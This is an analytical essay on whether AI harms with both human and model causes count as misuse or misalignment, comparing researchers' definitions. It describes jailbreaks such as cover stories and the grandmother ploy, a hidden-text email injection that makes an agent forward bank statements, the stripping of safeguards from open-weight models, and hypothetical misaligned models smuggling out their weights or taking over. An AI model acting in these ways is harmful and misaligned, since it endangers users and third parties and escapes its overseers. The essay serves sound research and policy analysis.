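# Misuse or misalignment: how AI harms with both human and model causes are classified

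## Two causes, one label: the problem in outline

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence usually sort them by cause. They call harm *misuse* when a person deliberately causes it with an AI system, and *misalignment* when it comes from the system acting against its developers' intentions. Companies plan their safety work around these two categories, and researchers and governments argue over which danger deserves attention first. But many harms require both a person who asks for something harmful and a system that does what its developers trained it not to do.

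In a simple example, a man falsely tells a chatbot that he runs a pest-control business and asks how a customer might be poisoned, saying he wants to prevent it. The chatbot's developer trained it to withhold instructions for poisoning people, and it would have refused a blunt request, but it gives him the instructions because of his story. He follows them, and his neighbour ends up in hospital.

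The usual test of whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Here, nobody would have been hurt if the man had had no plan, or if the chatbot had refused despite his story. Both causes pass, so the test can't be used to choose between them. A harm that required both a human act and a model failure is a *mixed-cause harm*.

The case assumes that the man could not easily have found the same instructions elsewhere. If he could have found them in any library, the chatbot's failure made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

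People disagree about whether to blame the model or the user when a jailbreak works. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* blames the model. It argues that a model trained on so much of the internet should be able to tell that such answers are unwelcome, yet it gives them even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. Commenters on the forum post *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* lean towards blaming the user. They distinguish tricking a model into saying something offensive from a chatbot turning on its user unprompted, as Microsoft's Bing Chat seemed to do in 2023, and they see mainly the unprompted behaviour as an alignment failure. One commenter would classify cases by how much effort it takes to get the unintended result.

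A lawsuit that reached a California court in November 2026 closely resembles the invented case. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, a North Carolina man alleges that his wife asked ChatGPT about a poison, presented her questions as self-protection, and got answers that helped her plan to kill him. He says he fell violently ill. Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police. According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

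The husband also alleges that the chatbot fed his wife's mistrust of him as the marriage broke down, which has no parallel in the pest-control story. If he is right, the model helped form the intention that would make the case one of misuse, and the human and model causes are no longer cleanly separate. Daily Pioneer reports that chatbot makers facing similar suits deny direct responsibility for their users' crimes and argue that product liability law does not cover what a chatbot writes.

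### How a model comes to refuse, and how it fails to

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The first stage of training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model is good at predicting how a passage continues. The passages include chemistry, medicine and accounts of crimes, and nothing in this stage teaches the model to withhold any of this information.

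Developers add that later, through *refusal training*. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, until declining becomes its usual response. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list this among their protections against misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind. They would prefer to remove the dangerous ability altogether, but report that nobody has found a technically satisfactory way to do it. So a model that refuses to explain a poison generally still has the explanation in its weights, and refusal training has only made the model much less likely to give it.

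A *jailbreak* is an input crafted to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The pest-control story is a simple example. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a more laborious one, which fills the prompt with hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers so that the model continues the pattern. Jailbreaks still work on leading products. In May 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that they needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid.

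A model may also comply with a harmful request without being tricked. A *failure to refuse* is any compliance with a harmful request, with or without a jailbreak. Refusal training relies on examples, which never cover every wording and setting of a request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* collects tests in which models refused most or all harmful requests in an ordinary chat, but often complied with equally direct harmful requests when software let them operate a web browser. If the man in the opening case had simply asked for the instructions and got them, his intentions would have been just as bad, but he would not have deceived the model.

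### Agents, hidden instructions and open weights

A model that operates a browser is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account to pursue a goal with little or no human supervision. If a chatbot fails to refuse, it can tell the man how to poison his neighbour, but he still has to do it. An agent that fails to refuse might order the materials and arrange the delivery, carrying out part of the harmful act itself.

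Agents also read a lot of text that their users did not write, which makes *prompt injection* possible. In this attack, a third party hides instructions in that text to make the model act against its user. For example, a woman might ask an agent to summarise her email. One message contains a line, in white type on a white background, telling any AI system to forward her bank statements to an outside address, and the agent forwards them. The attack works because the model receives the request and the email as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read. As in the poisoning case, the person who intended the harm was not the user.

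The vocabulary is not settled. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user gets an agent to do something that its safety training permits but that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as those of the business that set it up. For example, a customer might talk a shop's customer-service agent into writing his school essay. In that paper, jailbreaking means trying to get the agent to do something it should refuse no matter who asks. From here on, prompt injection always means the third-party kind.

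So far, the developer has kept the model's weights, and users have reached the model through a website or an app. Developers of *open-weight models* publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can also train it further, for instance on examples of compliance, until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. It finds that the hardest to remove is careful filtering of the training data, which keeps dangerous material from getting into the weights.

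Open weights complicate the opening question. If the man downloads a model, trains away its refusals and then asks about poison, the model that answers him does what its most recent trainer wanted but acts against the wishes of the company that first built it. Whether the model has failed depends on whether it is judged by his wishes or the company's.

### Four words for harm, and one box to tick

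Besides misuse and misalignment, two more words are in common use, and Shah and colleagues set out all four side by side. In their usual meanings:

- *Misuse* is harm that follows because a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause it. A hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment* is harm that follows because the AI system acts against what its developers, or some other named party, intend. A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong.
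- A *mistake* is harm that the system causes without having the information to foresee it. An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risk* is harm that arises from incentives and interactions and that no single person or system intends. Rival companies might each cut back on testing because the others have.

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo summarizes misuse as "humans using AIs to do bad things" and misalignment as "AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things". He suggests that the field drop the distinction. Other writers define misalignment much more broadly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction for policymakers from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes any departure from what developers or users intended, even a chatbot advising someone to walk to the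 car wash.

The poisoning fits at least three of the four descriptions. It is misuse, since the man meant to do harm. It looks like misalignment, since the chatbot did what its developer had trained it not to do. It is also arguably a mistake, since the chatbot could not check whether the pest-control business existed. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and leave gaps, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who or what is primarily responsible, but expect most real cases to be combinations.

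The overlap matters little for planning defences, because a company can guard against bad users and bad model behaviour at the same time. It matters more for counting incidents. An *incident database* is a public collection of reported events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, which Grey and Segerie describe, holds more than a thousand. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the monitor's records to break incidents down by the kind of harm, such as harm to rights, physical safety or economic assets.

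In the poisoning case, the kind of harm is easy to label because the neighbour suffered a physical injury, whoever was to blame. The cause is harder to label. If the form has only one box for it, the person filling it in has to choose one cause using some *coding rule*, written or unwritten. They would choose the man if the rule is to name whoever intended harm, or the chatbot if the rule is to name the part that failed. Two careful people using different rules could therefore agree on every fact of the case and still classify it differently.

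The popular prediction that catastrophic misuse will arrive before serious misalignment is particularly sensitive to this choice. The argument is that a malicious person brings the goal and most of the plan and needs only some help from the model, whereas a model that caused a catastrophe on its own would need both a harmful goal and the ability to achieve it alone. Shah and colleagues judged in April 2025 that the models of the time could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but added that this might soon change. Suppose the first catastrophe is a larger version of the pest-control story, in which someone talks a model past its refusals and uses its help to start an epidemic. Misuse came first if the label follows the person's intent, but if any system that does what its developers trained it not to do counts as misaligned, misalignment arrived in the same event. People who expect misuse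 first may answer that by serious misalignment they mean a system with harmful aims of its own, and that a model deceived by a cover story has none. That definition is reasonable, but it is already a rule for labelling mixed-cause harms, and the predicted order depends on it.

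## How definitions draw the line, and proposals to drop it

AI researchers' published definitions of misuse and misalignment mostly agree on simple cases. They differ on harms with both a human and a model cause, partly because some definitions concern intentions and others concern results. The larger reason is that alignment means acting in line with the user's wishes under one definition, the developer's wishes under another, and the interests of society under a third.

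### Who meant harm

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. They wanted to group dangers that call for similar defences, and a company defends itself against a hostile customer and a hostile model in different ways.

Their plan counts harm as misuse only if the user is also acting against the developer's intent. They treat modifying a model as one way of using it, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals still seems to be a user misusing the company's product, rather than a new developer whose own intent is what matters. But the condition about the developer's intent leaves a gap. Suppose a criminal gang builds a model to help poisoners and sells access to it. A customer who poisons someone with its help has not gone against the developer's intent, and neither has the model, so on a strict reading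 the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment.

Misalignment, in the same plan, is harm that the system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to know this, and Shah and colleagues replace the word with a more exact condition. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words.

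An *extrinsic reason* lies in circumstances the system has no information about. Their example is an AI system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny and nobody had mentioned the funeral, so the harm is a mistake.

This makes misalignment a broad category that includes systems that aren't plotting anything. One example is a loan-screening system that rejects minority applicants because some part of it responds to their protected status. Another is a stock-trading system that was rewarded for profit and penalised only when caught trading on inside information, and that came to "honestly believe" its trades were legitimate. Shah and colleagues trace such behaviour either to faulty inputs, such as badly chosen rewards, or to flawed beliefs and goals that the model acquired in some other way, and they concede that the two causes may be hard to separate.

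One attraction of the definition is that it makes misalignment a property of the model itself. In principle, an investigator could establish it by examining the model on the inputs in question, without knowing about the people involved. For misuse, mistakes and structural risk, the investigator has to look at the circumstances in which people used the system. But examining the model means working out its reasons from its internal workings, and Shah and colleagues described that science in 2025 as still quite nascent. The classification of a jailbreak, for instance, depends largely on whether the model noticed signs that the cover story was false, which a transcript alone may not reveal.

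They also define mistakes more narrowly than everyday usage does. The harm must follow from a fairly short series of outputs, and the user must not have asked for it or intended it. Because the man in the pest-control story intended to poison someone, the harm isn't a mistake in this sense, though that label had seemed to fit.

None of this gives a rule for choosing one label. Shah and colleagues say the four areas are "not a categorization", because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. When a scenario belongs to several areas, they recommend starting with the defences for each, which doesn't help someone who can record only one cause.

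### Trying to do what somebody wants

An older and very influential definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano also calls this *intent alignment*.

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or even make a moral error, and still be aligned. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because alignment describes motives, not knowledge or ability. If the assistant buys apples, thinking H likes them, when H prefers oranges, the purchase is still aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to do what H wants.

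This is much narrower than the Google DeepMind test. If the biased loan-screening system is trying to judge applicants as the bank wishes, but a bias from training distorts the result, Christiano's definition would arguably treat the bias as an error by an aligned system. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the bias is an intrinsic reason, so the system is misaligned.

Christiano himself called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how a word like "motive" applies to an AI system, and he warned against simply equating a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but humans are not trying to maximise it. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic.

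For mixed-cause harms, the main difficulty is deciding who H is. The definition describes a relation between a system and its operator, and it applies whether the operator has good or bad intentions. If H is the man with the pest-control story, a chatbot that tries to give him what he wants is aligned with him, and a chatbot that refuses is not. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the danger that malicious people might have powerful AI systems that are aligned to them. A principal is the party for whom an agent acts. This kind of misuse is not a failure of alignment, because it depends on alignment having worked.

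Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) build an argument on that dependence in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a future system superior to humans in virtually every cognitive ability. Nobody could use such a system to set up a dictatorship unless it followed their instructions at least fairly reliably. Good alignment therefore creates a risk that whoever controls the AI will cause a catastrophe, while poor alignment creates a risk that the AI itself will take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first call this a dilemma but later treat it as a trade-off whose size depends on the context and the alignment method. They argue that some methods could in principle reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse easier, but they suspect that many current methods do make it easier.

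One definition counts a system as aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. This wording causes no problem when designers and users want the same thing. But when a user asks for something that the designers trained the model to refuse, the definition doesn't settle whether a model that complies is aligned.

Christiano's later account is similarly loose. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he described an aligned system as trying to do what "you" want, and shortly afterwards as trying to do what "we" want. His typical bad case was a system working against humanity, perhaps one trying to make a great many paperclips. The difference between "you" and "we" hardly matters there, since neither the operator nor anyone else wants the world filled with paperclips, but it matters a great deal when the operator wants something terrible and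 everyone else objects.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give up the idea that an assistant answers to one party. They describe alignment as a relationship among four: the AI assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, and they list six ways for this to happen:

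| Who gains | At whose expense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | The user | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| The AI assistant | Society | Its manipulation of the user spreads misinformation |
| The user | Society | It helps the user dominate other people |
| The developer | The user | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| The developer | Society | It earns money for the developer while creating undue risk |
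| Society | The user | It unduly limits the user's freedom for the sake of national security |

They add two cases in which nobody gains, such as a malfunction that simply injures the user.

Under the third row, a chatbot that helps a man poison his neighbour is misaligned even if its developer was happy for it to answer, because it favours its user at the expense of someone else. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. Under the last row, a chatbot that refused far too much would also be misaligned. The list leaves out some behaviour that a developer dislikes. For example, strong privacy protections might please users but deprive the company of valuable data, and Gabriel and Keeling say that a system with such protections could be aligned but not commercially viable.

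The word "disproportionately" is hard to apply because whoever uses it must already have a view of what each party is owed. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that the best principles would come from a fair process of social deliberation. That is an attractive answer, but someone who has to label an incident soon can't use it.

How misuse and misalignment relate depends on whose wishes or interests define alignment. If alignment means following the user's wishes, the two are almost mutually exclusive, because a poisoner would get little help from a model that refuses to follow its user. If it means following the developer's wishes, they are separate failures that can happen in the same event. If it means serving society's interests, a model that helps with a serious misuse is misaligned because it helps.

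### Two cases and four tests

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) instead defines the terms by who wanted the bad outcome. Misuse means that the people involved wanted it, and misalignment means that the AI wanted it but its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power didn't want the outcome, but it happened anyway through error. Grace set out these definitions to show how poorly they handle a scenario she considered likely.

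In that scenario, many companies buy AI systems that plan business strategy. The systems make money for their owners but slowly accumulate resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything in several hundred years. He buys one anyway because it would make his struggling business thrive, much as companies keep buying petrol vehicles while expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

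The other case is Shah and colleagues' misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. The four tests give these results:

| Test | Bob's business-strategy AI | The model that recruits a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: who has bad intent? | Misalignment and structural risk, but not misuse | Misalignment, and misuse if the criminal also uses the model to do harm |
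| Christiano: is the system trying to do what its operator wants? | No, even while Bob is satisfied | Not while the company operates it, but perhaps once the criminal does |
| Gabriel and Keeling: who gains at whose expense? | Misaligned, because the AI and Bob both gain at society's expense | Misaligned once users or society are worse off |
| Grace: who wanted the outcome? | Misuse and misalignment, and perhaps an accident too | Misalignment, and misuse if the criminal wanted what followed |

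Grace counts Bob as a misuser, but Shah and colleagues do not, because their definition requires intentional harm. Bob expects the system he buys to ruin the future and accepts this, but he doesn't buy it for that purpose. The system's own goal, however, is an intrinsic reason that its designers presumably would not endorse. The case is also an example of structural risk, since Bob's competitors would have bought such systems even if he had not.

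Christiano's definition gives the stranger result that the system is misaligned from the day Bob buys it. For decades it may do exactly what he hoped, and its behaviour need not reveal the misalignment. But it acts this way because it wants businesses to succeed in name, not because it is trying to do what Bob wants.

Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", because the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned system. She adds that it may also have been an accident by the technology's makers or by legislators, who let the decision fall to people like Bob. She considers the story a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a contrived exception.

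Keeping both "misuse" and "misalignment" can still be useful here because they point to different fixes. People would keep control of the resources if the systems genuinely served their owners, and the systems would never acquire those resources if Bob and everyone like him declined to buy them. Either fix might be enough, but better alignment could also lead more people like Bob to buy, since a strategy system he could trust would be an even better purchase.

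The recruited criminal fits the label of misuse less well than Shah and colleagues' brief remark suggests. They describe misuse as something a user does by instructing an AI system, but here the system instructs the criminal. He becomes a misuser in their sense if he then uses the stolen copy for a harmful purpose of his own. The theft can also change whether the model counts as aligned under Christiano's definition. Before the theft, the company operates the model, and the model is not trying to do what the company wants. Afterward, the criminal is the operator, and if the model sincerely helps him, it is aligned with its operator even though its weights are the same.

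Gabriel and Keeling's list has no entry for an AI that benefits by harming only its developer. A theft that hurt only the company would therefore fall outside the list, though the company would probably still consider the model misaligned. In Gabriel and Keeling's sense, the model would be misaligned only if users or the wider public were also worse off.

### Structure and negligence

Some writers think that refining these tests is a poor use of time because the categories hide what matters. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued against an earlier pair of terms, misuse and accident. By "accident" they meant harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, which covers most of what people now divide into misalignment and mistakes. They argued that both terms tend to focus attention on the last step in a long chain of causes, and that policy then focuses there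 too, for instance by punishing the person who misused the technology.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

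Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They also give an example in which a technology worked as intended and nobody misused it. According to a prominent but still debated account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to make rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. They worry that AI could have a similar effect on nuclear strategy. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a country with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

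They wanted this structural view to complement the other two, not replace them. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author write that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including one that is also misuse or an accident. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how far incentives contributed to a particular risk.

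Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, nevertheless made structural risk an area of its own. They reserve it for harms that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This excludes any mixed-cause harm in which one person supplies the human cause, such as the poisoning, where the neighbour would have been safe if the man had behaved differently. The structural perspective still applies to the poisoning, however. An investigator might ask whether the company released the chatbot with weak refusals because a rival was about to launch a product, a cause that neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" covers.

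David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected to the same pair of terms more angrily in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future. Krueger thinks that most of this risk is structural and resembles climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently and without regard for the harm to others unless regulation stops them. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. Most people are just somewhat selfish and, like Bob, will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

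Many of the replies concerned what "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that he usually associates the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how he understands industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who was later first author on the Google DeepMind plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

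Steven Byrnes added the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for which a presidential commission assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some such distinction because he needs a short way to say which kind of disaster he means. He finds that newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI must be about people who want to cause a disaster, even after he has repeatedly explained that he means disasters that the people who switched the AI on did not want. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

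The replies seem right about how the word "accident" is used, since people often blame each other for accidents. But Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes came to agree with him on that. Byrnes imagined a war in which generals on both sides order their AI systems to win, and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse. He still saw a "pretty solid" line between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Krueger doubted even that, since the designers of the two warring systems did not intend human extinction either.

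A comment on the post by Whittlestone and a co-author offers a finer scale, borrowed from law: intent, oblique intent (harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the person knows harm is possible), negligence (the person should have known it was possible) and accident (nobody could have expected the person to foresee it). Bob falls somewhere between recklessness and oblique intent, depending on how sure he was. The scale also applies to the company behind the chatbot. If it released the chatbot knowing how easily people can talk it past its refusals, it did not intend the harm but may have been reckless. A choice between blaming the man and blaming the chatbot leaves out the company's part.

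Rob Bensinger was less keen on legal vocabulary. Researchers who don't feel reckless may hear the phrase "recklessness risk" and conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. Whatever the terms, Bensinger thought it natural to distinguish between an AGI doing something terrible that its developers intended and doing something terrible that they didn't intend.

Bensinger also gave a rule for choosing a single label, which none of the definitions above includes. If someone tries to become dictator with an AGI but fails to align it, and the AGI causes a catastrophe of its own, he would count this as an accident, because it doesn't matter what a person wanted to do with the AI if they are completely unable to achieve it. In effect, the rule classifies a harm by whose plan succeeded. A case in which a model tricks a criminal into releasing it would therefore be an accident, while one in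 which a man poisons his neighbour as planned would be misuse.

The rule needs adjusting before it can cover ordinary chatbots. Bensinger's wording refers to what the *developers* intended, and in his example the developer and the would-be dictator appear to be the same person. In the poisoning, however, the developer is a company that never intended the harm, so his wording, taken literally, would make the poisoning an accident too.

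### One word for humans and AIs together

Richard Ngo proposes that people stop asking whether the human or the AI is responsible. His talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, gives a technical argument and a political one. The technical argument is that as AI systems become more autonomous, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to pursue a goal on its own. From then on, its behaviour will look much the same as if it had chosen the goal itself. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that this should decide how people classify the dangers.

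Ngo also thinks that much of the defensive work overlaps. A company that monitors its users needs much of the same equipment to monitor its models. Researchers also have to find the inputs that radically change a model's behaviour, whether someone has planted a hidden trigger, called a *backdoor*, or a misaligned model is behaving well until it decides that the moment has come to stop. Ngo even likens jailbreaks to secret messages between AI systems, because both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad and they differ only in who sends them.

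The political argument is that who the actors are matters more than whether they are human. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, yet people usually discuss these weapons as a misuse problem involving terrorists. That focus makes openly released models look dangerous, but states will have powerful AI whatever anyone releases. For someone worried mainly about states, open models might even be desirable, because they help with defence. Misaligned AI varies just as much, since a rogue model deployed throughout a major military is a very different problem from one on a lone server in the Bahamas.

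Ngo therefore suggests speaking of *misaligned coalitions*, groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He says that most of the time it is unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, and that perhaps no one in the coalition knows. He considers the coalition's size more important. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while those who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. Ngo hopes that a shared term will keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps over this difference. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, an online post, similarly says there is no obvious reason to think that power concentrated among humans is better than power concentrated among AIs, and invites anyone who disagrees to make the case.

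The proposal handles the recruited criminal very well. He and the model are working together to take something neither has a right to, so classifying the case no longer requires deciding who is using whom. It works less well for Bob, who buys a legal product to save his business, because his story may involve no illegitimate grab for power, even though AI systems end up with everything. It doesn't apply to the poisoning, since the man wants only to harm his neighbour. Ngo was thinking about large threats, so this is hardly a fault in the talk, but it means "misaligned coalition" cannot replace the older labels for most of the incidents people now report.

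Shah and colleagues give the main practical reason for keeping the older labels. They separate misuse from misalignment because defences against bad people differ significantly from defences against bad AI systems. To prevent misuse, they want to keep dangerous abilities from the wrong people, for instance by limiting a model to vetted users and protecting its weights from theft. Vetting users does nothing about a model that has harmful goals of its own, so their first line of defence against misalignment is better supervision during training, to keep the model from acquiring such goals. Even if that supervision succeeded completely, a thief could still retrain a stolen model to serve him.

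Their plan also supports part of what Ngo says, because it uses monitoring and access restrictions against both misuse and misalignment. If training fails to produce an aligned model, they recommend treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy. They describe one of their tests for misaligned models as an extension of *red teaming* for misuse, in which a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. So the two kinds of defence differ most when a company is training a model and deciding who may use it, and become more alike once the model is running and the company is trying to catch harmful behaviour from any source.

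Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a stronger reason not to merge the two. If they are right, a change that reduces one danger can increase the other. A method that made AI systems follow their operators more faithfully would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Someone who counted only misaligned coalitions might miss this tradeoff, because the number of coalitions could stay the same while control moved from the AIs to the humans. The argument is strongest when alignment means obedience to an operator. It is much weaker under Gabriel and Keeling's account, in which an assistant that helped a dictator would not be aligned.

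Ngo's proposal has not replaced the older terms. Windows on Theory's blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) still discusses catastrophic misuse separately from misalignment and loss of control. It puts the concentration of power among a few people under a third heading and calls these families of scenarios "non-mutually-exclusive".

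## Is a failure to refuse an alignment failure?

When a chatbot explains a poison to a man who means to use it, nobody doubts that he misused the chatbot. People disagree about whether the chatbot was also misaligned. The 2026 essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* gives the fullest argument that it was. The essay considers only blatant requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe or for help attacking a hospital, where hardly anyone would defend compliance. Its argument has four steps:

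1. The developer's aim is clear. Nobody who graded answers during training marked a nerve-agent recipe as a good one, so training pushed in the right direction.
2. The model can tell that the request is harmful. After reading so much of the internet, it should be able to predict that people would disapprove of an answer.
3. The model refuses the blunt request but complies when someone changes the wording, language or format.
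4. So the model did not learn the rule its developer meant to teach, which was roughly to refuse help with anything that will foreseeably cause serious harm. It learned something narrower that gave the same results on the training examples.

The essay calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that got correct feedback in training but, in a new situation, competently does something its designers did not want. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated world earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, another bot often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe its score.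 Following the bot and finding the right order had earned the same points in training, so training had not favoured the intended goal.

Similarly, a model that refuses requests that would cause serious harm might behave just like one that refuses anything similar to what it was trained to refuse, until someone words a request in an unusual way.

More broadly, the essay argues against the hope that alignment will come easily because human values appear throughout the training data and capable systems will learn them. If that were true, a rule against helping people commit atrocities should be among the easiest to teach, because it is simple and common in the data, and companies have reinforced it for years. Yet people jailbreak new models within days of release.

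### Was the aim clear?

Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss a real failure to refuse by InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. This may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which InstructGPT was trained on mostly innocent questions and learned to give an informative answer to anything.

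But OpenAI had told the people grading the answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The graders might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the model learned what they taught it. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the graders had been inconsistent. Shah, Varma and colleagues therefore list this case only as a "possible example".

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) offers a rival diagnosis, attributing jailbreaking to *reward misspecification*, a fault in what training rewards rather than in what the model learns from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together. The essay avoids much of the difficulty by choosing extreme requests, since it is hard to imagine a grader rewarding a nerve-agent recipe. Its argument is weaker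 for milder requests, such as the one for shoplifting advice, where a grader might reasonably have rewarded either an answer or a refusal.

The Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues counts both faults as misalignment, so the choice between these diagnoses matters little for classification. The company still has to know which diagnosis is right to decide whether to correct its grading or use a wider range of examples.

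The forum post *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* raises a more cynical objection. The poster guesses that OpenAI did not really care whether a determined user could extract forbidden text, and mainly wanted to keep embarrassing output out of normal use. If so, a jailbreak does not defeat the company's real aim. The guess is believable for rude words, but much less so for poisons and attacks on hospitals, where a company has strong legal and commercial reasons to want refusals to hold.

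### A model that was told a lie

Even if the aim was clear, the model may have had a good excuse, because some jailbreaks describe unusual circumstances in which answering would be right. In one well-known example, the user claims to have often heard a weapon recipe from their dead grandmother and asks to hear it again for comfort. A commenter on the jailbreaking essay argues that the model's moral judgement here is reasonable, because if the story were true, the user would already know the recipe and repeating it would do no further harm. The commenter calls the model a "sucker" but thinks its values are fine. Another commenter compares such a model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys a planet because adults have told him it is a simulation.

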